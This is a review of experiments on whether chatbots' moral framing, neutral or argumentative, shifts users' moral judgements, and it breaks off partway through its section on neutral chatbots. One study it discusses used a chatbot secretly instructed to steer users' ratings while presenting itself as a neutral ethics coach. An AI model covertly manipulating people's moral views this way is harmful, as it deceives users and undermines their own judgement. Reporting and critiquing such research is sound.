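# Does the way AI systems frame moral issues change what users think is right? The experimental evidence

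## The claim that neutrality endorses, and how it can be tested

People ask AI chatbots moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal or whether it is all right to eat meat. The chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. Every answer involves framing, the choice of which considerations, values and words to put forward. A chatbot can argue for one view, lay out several, or give practical help without mentioning ethics. Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments to test whether these choices change what users think is right.

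Many of the questions concern practices that some people think seriously wrong and others accept. On these, the large developers mostly want their models to stay neutral. OpenAI (2025) publishes a description of how its models should behave, the Model Spec. The October 2025 edition told them to answer moral questions such as the one about euthanasia "without taking a stance". It made an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, so the model should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition in October 2026, organized around five core values. In Taiwan, 林 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that objectivity remains the default unless a user or developer asks for a particular viewpoint. Anthropic's corresponding document, *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), sets a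 similar default for political subjects, where the models should give balanced information and generally not offer unsolicited opinions.

### The argument, with meat as the example

Some critics think that this kind of neutrality conveys approval, because a speaker who could have objected did not. This is the tacit-endorsement argument. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a quick dinner and gets a chicken recipe, or asks whether eating pork is wrong and gets a list of considerations for and against. If factory farming is as bad as its critics believe, people would expect a well-informed adviser to object. When the chatbot doesn't, the user concludes that there is little to object to, and a practice that might have troubled them comes to seem ordinary. *Plant-Based Defaults*, a forum post about ChatGPT's tendency to suggest meat and fish, describes such suggestions as "a form of status quo endorsement".

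Models do treat farmed animals roughly as the argument supposes, or did recently. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked four models, all now old, to complete statements about killing, processing or eating animals. The models gave neutral or approving answers 59% of the time on average for pigs, cows and chickens, but refused about 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins. The researchers warn that neutral or approving answers risk entrenching attitudes that harm animals, but they tested only models, not readers.

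Philosophers of language have argued for some time about whether silence implies approval. Sanford Goldberg holds that people in a conversation may assume, by default, that a listener who says nothing accepts the speaker's claim. *Silence and Objecting* (2018) criticises that principle as disconnected from the actual world, and Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence reconsidered*, argues that silence can communicate acceptance in one case and dissent in another. The meaning of a chatbot's silence depends largely on what the user expects of it. Someone who knows that it never takes sides on anything controversial can't infer from its failure to condemn eating pork that it approves. But the models do condemn some things. A user who has seen one call slavery wrong, or refuse to talk about eating a dog, has some reason to take its even tone about pigs as a sign that it considers eating them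 acceptable.

No experiment will settle whether silence counts as endorsement, which is partly a question of meaning and responsibility. Experiments can test whether silence changes anyone's mind, but the argument mixes two separate claims about that.

### Normalisation and lost correction

The normalisation claim is that neutral answers make users more inclined to see the practice as acceptable or ordinary. The lost-correction claim is that neutral answers leave users' views unchanged, when an AI that objected would have changed them.

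*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that even taking no position "implicitly favors the stronger side". In a society where most people eat meat, that could be true because chatbots make meat eaters more comfortable. It could equally be true because nobody changes their view and the majority already accepted eating meat. These two explanations are easy to confuse. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 makes a similarly ambiguous claim about refusals, that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative", and offers objective discussion as the remedy.

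Suppose people rate the acceptability of eating factory-farmed pork from 0 to 100, and those who have not talked to an AI average 60. If neutral answers normalise the practice, people who get one will average more than 60, say 65. If neutral answers only leave existing views uncorrected, people who get one will still average 60, while people who talk to an AI that objects will average less, say 52.

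| Comparison | Normalisation | Lost correction |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral AI and no AI conversation | More acceptance with the neutral AI | No difference |
| Neutral AI and an AI that objects | More acceptance with the neutral AI | More acceptance with the neutral AI, because the objection lowers it |
| Neutral AI and an AI that approves | The neutral AI moves users in the same direction as approval, perhaps less far | The neutral AI moves nobody; approval may raise acceptance |

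An experiment that compares only a neutral chatbot with an objecting one will find a gap whether neutrality makes users more accepting or the objection makes them less accepting. Adding a group that has no AI conversation lets researchers separate the two effects. If the neutral group averages 65, the group with no conversation 60 and the objecting group 52, then 5 points of the 13-point gap come from normalisation and 8 from the objection.

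A finding of no change counts against normalisation but is compatible with lost correction. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) detected no difference in policy views between people who talked to a both-sides chatbot and people who talked to none. This is evidence against a push large enough for the study to detect, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot that objected would have changed people's views. Establishing lost correction requires separate evidence that objections work, because if an objecting AI changed nobody's views either, there was no correction to lose.

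A balanced answer about pork might also lower acceptance of eating it, because the answer includes the case against, which many meat eaters seldom hear. Neither claim predicts this outcome.

Calling an AI's objection a "correction" assumes that the practice it objects to really is wrong. An experiment can show that an objecting AI changes minds, but the same AI might be just as effective when its objection is mistaken. The large number of users makes an AI's silence look harmful, but Anthropic also gives scale as a reason for caution, because Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society.

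### Attitudes, norms and behaviour

A moral attitude is a person's own judgement of how right, wrong or acceptable something is. A perceived norm is what the person believes other people, or experts, do or approve of. Behaviour is what the person does. In a study of eating pork, a researcher might ask people how wrong it is, ask them what share of ethicists think it is wrong, or record what they order for lunch.

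An answer can change a reader's moral view, their impression of informed opinion, or their behaviour without changing the other two. Two paragraphs of equal length, one for each side, might leave a reader's own view unchanged but suggest that informed opinion is evenly split. Fisher and colleagues call a version of this "both-sidesism", in which an answer treats less credible viewpoints as equally valid. Behaviour can also change when moral views don't. *Plant-Based Defaults* cites a review in which people chose 53% to 87% fewer meat options when the plant-based meal was the default. This is good evidence about what people order but weak evidence about their moral attitudes, since a diner can accept the default without thinking about ethics.

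Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral answer as one that opposing groups approve of equally, and as much as possible. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 divisive issues, and answers that gave both sides came closest to this ideal most often. A reader can approve of an answer whether or not it changes their view, so these ratings cannot distinguish normalisation from lost correction.

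### What an AI can do besides object

An AI system can be "neutral" in several ways when a user asks whether eating pork is wrong, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

An AI argues a side when it makes the case that eating pork is wrong, or that it is fine. Experimenters usually produce this with a steered model, which they have instructed to argue or hold a particular position. Value-laden framing is less overt. The model might dwell on the suffering of pigs or on family tradition, and may never state a verdict. An unsteered model is given a topic but no position, and answers as it normally would. Its answers are natural but not necessarily neutral, because a model can lean toward one side without being instructed to.

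A balanced presentation sets out the main positions and favours none. The version that Stray and colleagues used gave each side one short paragraph and closed with a sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. A hedged answer leans one way or avoids a verdict, using soft phrases such as "there are concerns", "it depends" or "many people feel differently". Anthropic wants balance on political subjects, but it counts "deliberately vague or non-committal answers" as a breach of honesty when they are meant to avoid controversy or placate people.

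Silence means leaving a moral issue out of a reply, as when an AI gives a pork recipe without mentioning the pig. The user may not have raised the issue. In a refusal, the user asks about it and the AI declines to discuss it. Fisher and colleagues add avoidance, where the AI replies on the same subject but doesn't answer the question. They point out that avoidance can mislead. If a user asks how much of the budget schools should get and the model replies that they now get 30%, the user may take 30% as the recommendation.

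The argument that neutrality is tacit endorsement seems strongest when an AI system doesn't mention a moral objection, so the user never sees it, and weakest when the system gives a balanced presentation that includes the objection.

### How the experiments work

In most of these studies, a computer randomly assigns participants to different versions of the AI. The groups therefore differ at the outset only by chance, so a later gap too large to be due to chance must come from the AI. Participants in the control condition, the comparison group, have no AI conversation or have one about an unrelated subject.

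The experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues is a good example of the design. They recruited 1,523 Americans through Prolific, an online survey service, and showed each person one policy proposal on each of four topics (gun control, immigration, policing and taxes). For each topic, a computer randomly assigned the participant to one of six conditions. Two used models instructed to argue the conservative or the liberal side. Two more used conservative-leaning or liberal-leaning models instructed only to stay on topic and behave naturally. The last two were a chatbot that presented both sides and no conversation. Participants assigned a chatbot had three minutes with it before choosing "support" or "oppose"; the rest chose immediately. In 391 cases, the participant typed nothing during the three minutes. The researchers kept these cases in the main analysis because dropping them would have undone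 the random assignment, although keeping them dilutes any effect of talking to the chatbot.

They did not ask participants to rate the proposals before the conversation. Many other experiments include an initial rating and then measure how far each person moved. Before-and-after ratings make small effects easier to detect and show who moved and in which direction. However, people who have just given a rating may stick to it to stay consistent.

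A follow-up repeats the question days or weeks later. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) explains that a shift that outlasts the conversation points to a deeper change than a momentary one. Aldahoul and colleagues measured views only once, immediately after the chat, and they note that the effects of a single political advertisement typically fade within days or weeks. Normalisation is supposed to be slow and cumulative, so a study of one short session is poorly suited to detecting it, even with a follow-up.

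Participants may also guess the aim of a study and give the answer they think the researcher wants. Someone who has just spent ten minutes with a chatbot that condemns pig farming, and then has to rate pig farming, can tell which answer that is. Aldahoul and colleagues hid the condition from participants, who knew only whether a chat box was on the screen, but nobody can hide the content of a conversation from the person having it. A chatbot that objects gives a strong hint of the desired answer, while one that presents both sides gives none, so this guessing will tend to exaggerate the lost correction more than it exaggerates normalisation.

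Regression to the mean is harder to spot. Ratings contain noise, so a person who gives an extreme rating today will on average give a milder one tomorrow, even if nothing happens in between. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot instructed to raise a user's rating of an immoral event if it started below 5 on a nine-point scale, and to lower it if it started above 5. Noise alone would move ratings in the same directions. Isolating the chatbot's effect requires a control condition in which people with similar starting ratings rate the same events twice and nobody tries to persuade them.

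Averages can also hide opposite movements. Suppose that after a balanced answer about eating pork, 30 people in 100 become ten points more accepting, 30 become ten points less accepting, and 40 don't change. The average change is zero, even though 60 people moved. Comparing how far people move in either direction, with and without the AI, would reveal this. A question that offers only "support" or "oppose" misses even more, because someone who used to think a practice monstrous and now thinks it slightly regrettable would answer "oppose" both times.

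### Reading the numbers

For ratings on a scale, researchers often report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If the neutral-AI group averages 64, the control group averages 60 and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 4/20, or 0.2, which is by convention a small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the neutral-AI group would score above the control group's average, compared with 50% if the AI had no effect.

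The usual measure for yes-or-no answers is the odds ratio, where 1 means no difference. Odds are the share who say yes divided by the share who say no, so 50% support means odds of 1. An odds ratio of 1.25 raises those odds to 1.25, which is about 56% support (1.25/2.25). The same ratio means fewer percentage points when support is near 0% or 100%. If 90% already accept a practice, the odds are 9, and multiplying by 1.25 gives 11.25, or about 92% support. So for something as widely accepted as eating meat, even a sizable odds ratio for further acceptance means very few additional people accept it.

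A result that is "not statistically significant" means only that the study failed to detect an effect. In an equivalence test, researchers fix in advance the smallest effect they would care about, then check whether the data rule out effects that large. Suppose they set the margin at odds ratios of 0.80 and 1.25, and two invented studies both estimate an odds ratio of 1.05. The larger study has a 90% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with its data) of 0.92 to 1.20. This interval lies entirely inside the margin, so the study supports the claim that there is no effect large enough to care about. (The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.) The smaller study has an interval of 0.70 to 1.58, so it does not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. A hasty summary would report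 both studies as finding no effect, but only the larger one is real evidence against normalisation.

The result of the test then depends on the margin. Aldahoul and colleagues chose 1.25 as the smallest effect of interest for a single version of the AI. When opinion is evenly divided, a chatbot could win over five people in every hundred and its effect would still be within that margin.

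## When an AI argues for a moral judgement

When an AI takes a side on a moral question, it can change what people think is right, at least where they had no firm view, but the largest published figures overstate how much. The size of this effect helps show what an AI gives up by staying neutral.

### Verdicts on trolleys and laptops

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, psychologists began testing whether its moral arguments change people's judgements. For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it argued sometimes for and sometimes against. They then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers, attributed to either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor", and asked for their own judgement on the trolley problem, in which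 a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In one version, saving the five means pushing a large stranger off a bridge. *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), by the same researchers, gives the results for that version: 63% of people thought the sacrifice right after reading an argument for it, and 25% after reading an argument against it.

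That gap is probably too large. The researchers analysed only the 767 people who could afterwards name both the adviser and the side it took. They had registered this rule in advance, but it may have tended to exclude people whom the advice had failed to sway. Someone who read an argument against pushing, and still favoured pushing, might well misremember the advice as agreeing with them.

The study is best known for finding that 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Many of them must have been right, since even a gap of 38 percentage points means that most people would have given the same answer whichever advice they read. But the judgements that participants said they would have made unaided still leaned towards the advice they had read, so it influenced some of them without their realising it.

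*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies in Britain on dilemmas that a user might bring to a chatbot. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. In the first study, 189 people read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written in favour of either the selfish or the altruistic option. They then marked what should be done on a 100-point slider. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points nearer the selfish end than people who read altruistic advice.

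Some participants thought the advice came from ChatGPT and others thought it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the supposed source made no detectable difference to how much the advice changed their judgements. Earlier research gave reason to expect a difference. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, which tests models programmed with an ethical theory, cites findings that people distrust algorithmic advice because they think an algorithm has no mind.

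The first study is too small to show on its own that the label doesn't matter. Given its margin of error, the AI label could have raised or lowered the effect by roughly ten points, which is nearly as large as the effect itself. The better evidence is that several experiments had similar results. Krügel and colleagues found almost the same influence under both labels, and Wolff, in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers across four studies. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) also reports substantial changes of mind after people heard counterarguments from an AI, but no group in that study heard them from a human.

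In their second study, Landes and colleagues asked 490 people to judge a dilemma before and after getting advice on it from "AdviceAI". After the first judgement, participants asked AdviceAI their own questions, and the researchers had set it up to give either helpful or useless answers. When one person asked the useless version how to handle teammates who don't do their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated this version far lower, but its later advice on the dilemma changed their judgements about as much as the helpful version's did.

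The researchers report an average change of 18.5 points out of 100. This figure ignores direction, so a ten-point move against the advice counts the same as a ten-point move towards it. It also includes any change that would have happened without the advice. Using a statistical model that separates the directions, the researchers estimate that selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, while altruistic advice moved them between 6 and 11 points the other way. Even this test favoured finding an effect, because the researchers chose its two dilemmas from those where advice had worked in the first study.

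### Deference and weighing reasons

A person whom an adviser convinces that eating pork is wrong may have deferred to the adviser, weighed the reasons, or done some of each. Deferring means believing the claim because the adviser made it. Someone who only defers would have believed the opposite if the adviser had said so, and may be unable to explain their new view to anyone else. Weighing the reasons means thinking about the pigs and deciding for oneself that the argument is good, which a person can do even if they don't trust the adviser at all.

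Landes and colleagues designed their third study to tell these apart. They gave 663 people one of three kinds of selfish advice. Some got the same reasoned advice as before. Others got a recommendation without reasons, padded to a similar length with a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The rest got a recommendation with absurd reasons, for instance that laptops become sentient and resent being sold cheaply. If people weigh reasons, the reasoned advice should work better than the recommendation without reasons.

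Adding reasons did not make the advice detectably more persuasive. The recommendation alone moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option, while the published averages imply a shift of about 10 points for the reasoned advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. Absurd reasons seem to have backfired, since people who read them moved 6.9 points in the altruistic direction. The researchers hadn't predicted this result and advise caution about it. They conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as nothing about it looks obviously wrong, a habit they call "seems good enough".

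Krügel and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger experiment. They gave 1,269 people a dilemma about sacrificing one person, along with advice from ChatGPT that either did or didn't include an argument. Without an argument, 77% approved of the sacrifice when ChatGPT recommended it and 23% when it advised against it. With an argument, the figures were 70% and 27%, so the argument did not make the advice more persuasive. The same was true when the advice was attributed to a human adviser. In the published version, *Justification optional*, the researchers suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, advice should have less influence on people who don't feel torn, and most meat eaters presumably don't feel torn about eating meat.

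This may not all be deference. The bare recommendation in the laptop case advised selling "for more money", which is itself the main reason for the selfish option, and the restatement then gave both prices, so participants could work out the argument themselves. The argument is also easy to guess in a trolley dilemma, where the choice is between five deaths and one. A recommendation may therefore work partly by drawing attention to one side of the question, and people may then judge for themselves that the reasons on that side are good. To separate this from deference, researchers would need a case where the reasons are hard to guess. Participants mostly rejected the idea that an AI's recommendation was a reason to change their answer, but the trolley study shows that such reports are poor evidence.

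The effect of an AI giving no verdict depends largely on whether people mostly defer to it or mostly weigh its reasons. If they mostly defer, an answer that only lists considerations about eating pork should leave their views roughly unchanged, because it gives them nothing to defer to. Withholding a verdict would then lose a real chance to correct them, since one sentence calling the practice wrong might have moved them. If they mostly weigh reasons, a balanced answer can move them without a verdict, towards whichever side they had heard less about.

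Deference could also produce normalisation, but only if the user took the AI's even tone as an implicit judgement that eating pork is fine, and then deferred to that judgement. Landes and colleagues had no condition that gave reasons without a recommendation, so their results don't show how often people interpret an even tone this way. Their results do complicate the idea of correction, since a user who gives up pork because a chatbot disapproved has gained little moral understanding. For this reason, Landes and colleagues find deference worrying even when the advice is good.

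### Pressure without a verdict

An AI can push users towards a moral judgement without stating its own. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* describes an experiment of this kind by Yue Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong. The 53 participants, whose average age was 23, rated how immoral eight events were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). The events were minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again. Four of the conversations were about the event. The other four, the control condition, were about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight events again.

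The chatbot that discussed the events had secret instructions to bring ratings above 5 down and ratings below 5 up. It was told to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and to steer users mostly by asking questions, without ever stating the direction. It brought up foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and the duties of the person's role to make users stricter, and motives, pressure and the chance to put things right to make them more lenient.

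| Events | People | Before | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed towards leniency | same 26 | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Control | same 26 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Pushed towards leniency | all 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control | all 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Only 26 of the people who returned had rated any of the discussed events below 5, so the result for strictness comes only from them. Both sets of ratings that the chatbot targeted moved in the direction it argued for, and the control ratings hardly moved.

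The paper's effect sizes are hard to believe and seem inconsistent with one another. The abstract gives values of Cohen's d from 0.735 to 1.576 straight after the chats, and up to 2.069 two weeks later, though the results section gives that last figure as 2.269. But a combined measure, which counts movement in the intended direction, has a d of only 0.181, rising to 0.413. When the same people give both ratings, researchers often calculate d by dividing the average change by the standard deviation of the changes, as *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* explains. The large values appear to be those standard deviations, printed by mistake as d. For the strict pushes, dividing the change of 1.25 by 1.576 gives a d of 0.79. With 26 people, that matches the reported p-value of 0.001, whereas a d of 1.576 would give a far smaller one. The same check gives consistent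 results for the other three comparisons among the 26.

With that correction, d falls from 0.79 after the chat to 0.65 two weeks later for the strict pushes, and from 0.54 to 0.51 for the lenient pushes. The test statistics for the combined measure imply a fall from 0.49 to 0.31. These are still substantial effects for a five-minute chat, but they don't support the paper's claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. The averages did move a little further, but people's changes also became more varied.

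Regression to the mean is the more serious problem because it would move ratings in the same direction as the chatbot did. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that it is easily mistaken for a programme's effect when there is no equivalent comparison group, and the control events in the table are not equivalent. Their average is near the middle of the scale because it combines high and low ratings. Regression would lower the high ratings and raise the low ones, so the changes would largely cancel out and the average would barely move.

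In their supplement, Teng and colleagues split the control events into those initially rated above 5 and those initially rated below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly during a conversation, while the ratings the AI pushed did. The difference in change between pushed and control ratings was statistically significant for strictness (p = 0.008) and barely so for leniency (p = 0.045). Regression to the mean therefore doesn't explain the immediate effect.

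The two-week result is much weaker under the same analysis. Over the two weeks, ratings of the high-rated control events also fell significantly, although no chatbot had discussed them, while ratings of the pushed events, which the chatbot had already lowered, stayed about the same. This narrowed the gap between the two groups, yet the researchers take it as proof that the persuasion lasted. Comparing the total change from the first rating to the last for pushed events and for control events that started equally high would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't report those figures.

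People's moral ratings are noisy enough for this to matter. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), 288 people rated the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart, with no AI or persuasion. About half of the ratings changed, 14% of them crossed to the other side of the scale, and the correlation between the two weeks was 0.66. At that correlation, ratings move on average roughly a third of the way back toward the mean the second time. The Hong Kong participants' first ratings averaged about 6, so events that started at 7.5 would fall by about half a point on their own, and events that started at 3.2 would rise by nearly a whole point. The actual two-week changes were a fall of 0.67 among all 47 people and a rise of 1.48. The comparison is rough because the dilemmas, scale and interval all differ, but it suggests that most of the two-week change could have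 happened without the chatbot.

There is little other evidence on whether these effects last. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study in which military cadets received recommendations from an AI adviser, found that the cadets' moral judgements were malleable. It left open whether people who get such advice repeatedly would adopt the adviser's moral outlook.

Even the immediate effect might have come from thinking about the event rather than from the chatbot's arguments. Participants in the control condition talked about pets, not the event. Discussing the manager and the relative with anyone for five minutes might lead a harsh judge to notice an excuse and a lenient one to notice a victim. Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, its persuasion and this kind of reflection would move ratings in the same direction. Choosing the direction at random for every event would have made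 it possible to distinguish the two effects. The direction was random when a rating was exactly 5, but the paper doesn't report those cases separately. This matters for neutral answers because a balanced presentation also raises considerations that people may have missed, and might moderate their views in much the same way without being intended to persuade.

Participants rated the steering chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that chatted about pets, and the researchers infer that nobody noticed the steering. This evidence is indirect, because someone could give both chatbots similar ratings and still suspect that one was steering them. It would have been better to ask participants directly after the experiment whether they had noticed.

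### How far, and in what

These effects are modest as a share of each scale's range. The push towards leniency moved ratings by about 6% and the push towards strictness by about 16%. In the laptop and car dilemmas, advice with sensible reasons or no reasons moved ratings by between 6% and 18%. If a neutral answer had a third of the effect of a recommendation without reasons, it would move ratings by a little over 2 points out of 100. Ratings in the third laptop study had a standard deviation of about 33 points. With that much variation, an experiment that compared only final ratings would need about 3,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point shift. Collecting ratings before and after the answer would reduce that number, but most of the studies here would still have missed the shift.

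A change in one moral rating may also not extend to related ones. Teng and colleagues asked participants how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. The steering chatbot had a small effect on these answers immediately after the conversations, but the effect was gone two weeks later. When the researchers analysed the two directions separately, pushes toward leniency produced no significant change at any point, and pushes toward strictness produced one only at the follow-up. The researchers point out that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality. But if five minutes of conversation had altered people's "foundational moral values", as the abstract puts it, they would probably have wanted different punishments as well. They may only have changed their minds about how to rate a particular event on a nine-point scale.

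Studies of what people do bear even less directly on what they think is right. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss a decision with real incentives with a chatbot, to discuss it with another participant, or to get no advice. People preferred the chatbot's advice, but neither kind of adviser changed what they did. The same paper cites an earlier experiment in which advice that promoted dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI, so advice can change behaviour when it favours one course of action strongly enough.

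## When moral values are built into the AI's framing

In value-laden framing, an AI treats some values as the ones that matter. If a user asks about eating pork, the AI might discuss whether pigs have rights, or weigh the pleasure of the meal against the suffering on the farm. In either case, the user might think the AI is neutral. In experiments on this kind of framing, people's answers mostly moved towards the values the AI stressed. But most of the AIs also made recommendations or were instructed to persuade, so few of the results isolate the effect of the framing. Two of the experiments also included a neutral chatbot, and its users' views seem to have shifted too.

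### Rules and consequences

For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Pengzhao Lyu and colleagues built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong because they break moral rules, even when they would do more good than harm. The other reasoned from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Each participant discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots, in two or three exchanges per dilemma, and judged after each discussion whether the act was appropriate.

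Every dilemma describes a harmful act. In ten of them the harm brings about a greater good, so the two theories disagree. In the other ten the good is too small to justify the harm, so both theories reject the act. The researchers needed both kinds because someone who won't kill one person to save five may care a great deal about the rule against killing, or may just care little about the five.

Process dissociation, which Conway and Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, separates these two explanations. It assumes that a person judges by consequences in a share U of cases. In the rest, the person has a probability D of rejecting the harm because it breaks a rule, and otherwise accepts it. The person therefore rejects unjustified harms at a rate of U + (1 − U) × D and useful harms at a rate of (1 − U) × D. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives U, the utilitarian inclination.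 Dividing the second rate by 1 − U gives D, the deontological inclination.

If someone rejects 8 of the 10 unjustified harms and 6 of the 10 useful ones, U is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and D is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The table shows how different answers would change these scores.

| Invented person | Unjustified harms rejected | Useful harms rejected | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
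| More utilitarian only | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| More deontological only | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Rejects every harm | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 1 |

D is undefined for a person who rejects every unjustified harm and accepts every useful one, because their U is 1 and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The researchers had to drop one such person from their first study and four from their second.

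In the first study, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the two chatbots a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. The two groups' scores were nearly equal at the start. Right after the discussions, the group with the deontological chatbot scored higher on deontological inclination (d = 0.90) and the group with the utilitarian chatbot scored higher on utilitarian inclination (d = 0.98). Two weeks later, these differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73.

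This is much better evidence of a lasting effect than the Hong Kong study of pushes towards strictness and leniency. Regression to the mean can't explain the difference between the groups, because it would affect two randomly assigned groups in the same way. Discussion alone can't explain it either, since both groups discussed the same dilemmas. But the abstract's phrase "only slight decay" understates the decline, since the deontological difference shrank by about two-fifths.

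What lasted is less clear. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people internalised the principles, but they scored the same 20 dilemmas that people had discussed with the AI. A participant could have accepted the chatbot's view of each case and remembered some of the answers two weeks later, without adopting any general principle. As the table's last row shows, following a deontological adviser in every case would raise D to 1 and lower U to 0. In the second study, the deontological chatbot did raise D and lower U. To find out whether people had absorbed a principle, the researchers would have to ask about something the chatbot had never discussed.

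### From dilemmas to policies

In the second study, Lyu and colleagues did ask about policies that the chatbots had not discussed. They assigned 274 Americans to one of the two chatbots or to a control condition in which they answered the dilemmas alone. Everyone then rated 11 policies on two seven-point scales, one for agreement and one for how likely they were to vote in favour. The policies included abortion rights, euthanasia, compulsory organ donation, a near-total ban on private gun ownership, the death penalty, and torture of terrorists.

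People who talked to the deontological chatbot scored higher on deontological inclination (d = 0.77) and lower on utilitarian inclination (d = −0.75) than the control group. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian inclination (d = 0.67) but barely changed deontological inclination. The researchers report that the deontological chatbot, by raising deontological inclination, lowered agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and willingness to vote for all 11. They detected no such indirect effect of the utilitarian chatbot on any policy.

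These figures come from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. It multiplies the chatbot's effect on deontological inclination by the relationship between that inclination and support for the policy. For abortion rights, the chatbot raised the inclination score by 0.63 points. The reported indirect effect was −0.52 points, which implies that each extra point of inclination was associated with about 0.83 points less agreement (0.63 × −0.83 ≈ −0.52).

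An indirect effect is one component of the total effect, which is the difference between the two groups' average support. The total effect also includes the chatbot's effects by other routes, such as lowering utilitarian inclination. If those other routes had raised support for abortion rights by 0.52 points, the total effect would be zero and the indirect effect would still be −0.52. The article's main text reports only indirect effects, and the full mediation results are in a supplement. So the headline result does not by itself establish that people who talked to the deontological chatbot ended up less supportive of these policies than people who talked to no AI.

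The second half of the multiplication is also only a correlation, because the researchers could randomly assign chatbots but not moral inclinations. A religious upbringing might lead a participant both to reject harm in the dilemmas and to oppose abortion, and the analysis would then wrongly treat the first as a cause of the second. Several of the results are also statistically fragile. For example, the interval for agreement with euthanasia runs from −0.49 to −0.01, which barely excludes zero.

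The estimates are negative for every policy on the list, including both policies that American liberals tend to favour and ones that conservatives tend to favour. If the effect is real, its direction is what the researchers predicted. They argue that a person who thinks mainly in terms of rules worries more about doing wrong than about failing to do good. Voting for a new policy feels like doing something, while voting against it feels like leaving things alone, so this person prefers the status quo.

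But the study described every policy as new, so opposing a policy always meant keeping things as they were. People who had just gone through 20 dilemmas with an AI that objected to harmful acts may have been more willing to say no. Many of the policies also involve something a rule-minded person could object to in itself, such as torture or forced vaccination. Asking half the participants about repealing an existing policy would separate these explanations. Someone who prefers the status quo would oppose abolishing the death penalty, while someone who thinks the state must not kill would support abolishing it.

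A study of meat would have the same ambiguity. If users shifted towards the status quo, they would seem to accept pig farming if the researcher proposed banning it, and to oppose it if the researcher proposed allowing a new farm nearby. People can also prefer to leave things as they are without thinking they are right.

The control group in this study had no discussion, so comparing it with the chatbot groups doesn't separate the effect of the chatbot's moral theory from the effect of talking a dilemma through. For utilitarian inclination, the theory seems to matter more than discussion, because the control group's average lies almost exactly halfway between those of the two chatbot groups. The results for deontological inclination are harder to interpret, because discussion might have raised that score in both chatbot groups, with the utilitarian chatbot's arguments cancelling the rise in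 its own group. A third chatbot that discussed the dilemmas without favouring either theory would have helped separate the two effects.

### Neutral chatbots as the comparison

Two experiments on political spending and policy did include a neutral chatbot. The earlier one, *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, now long outdated. The neutral version declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions in a standard political quiz, while the other two nearly always took one.

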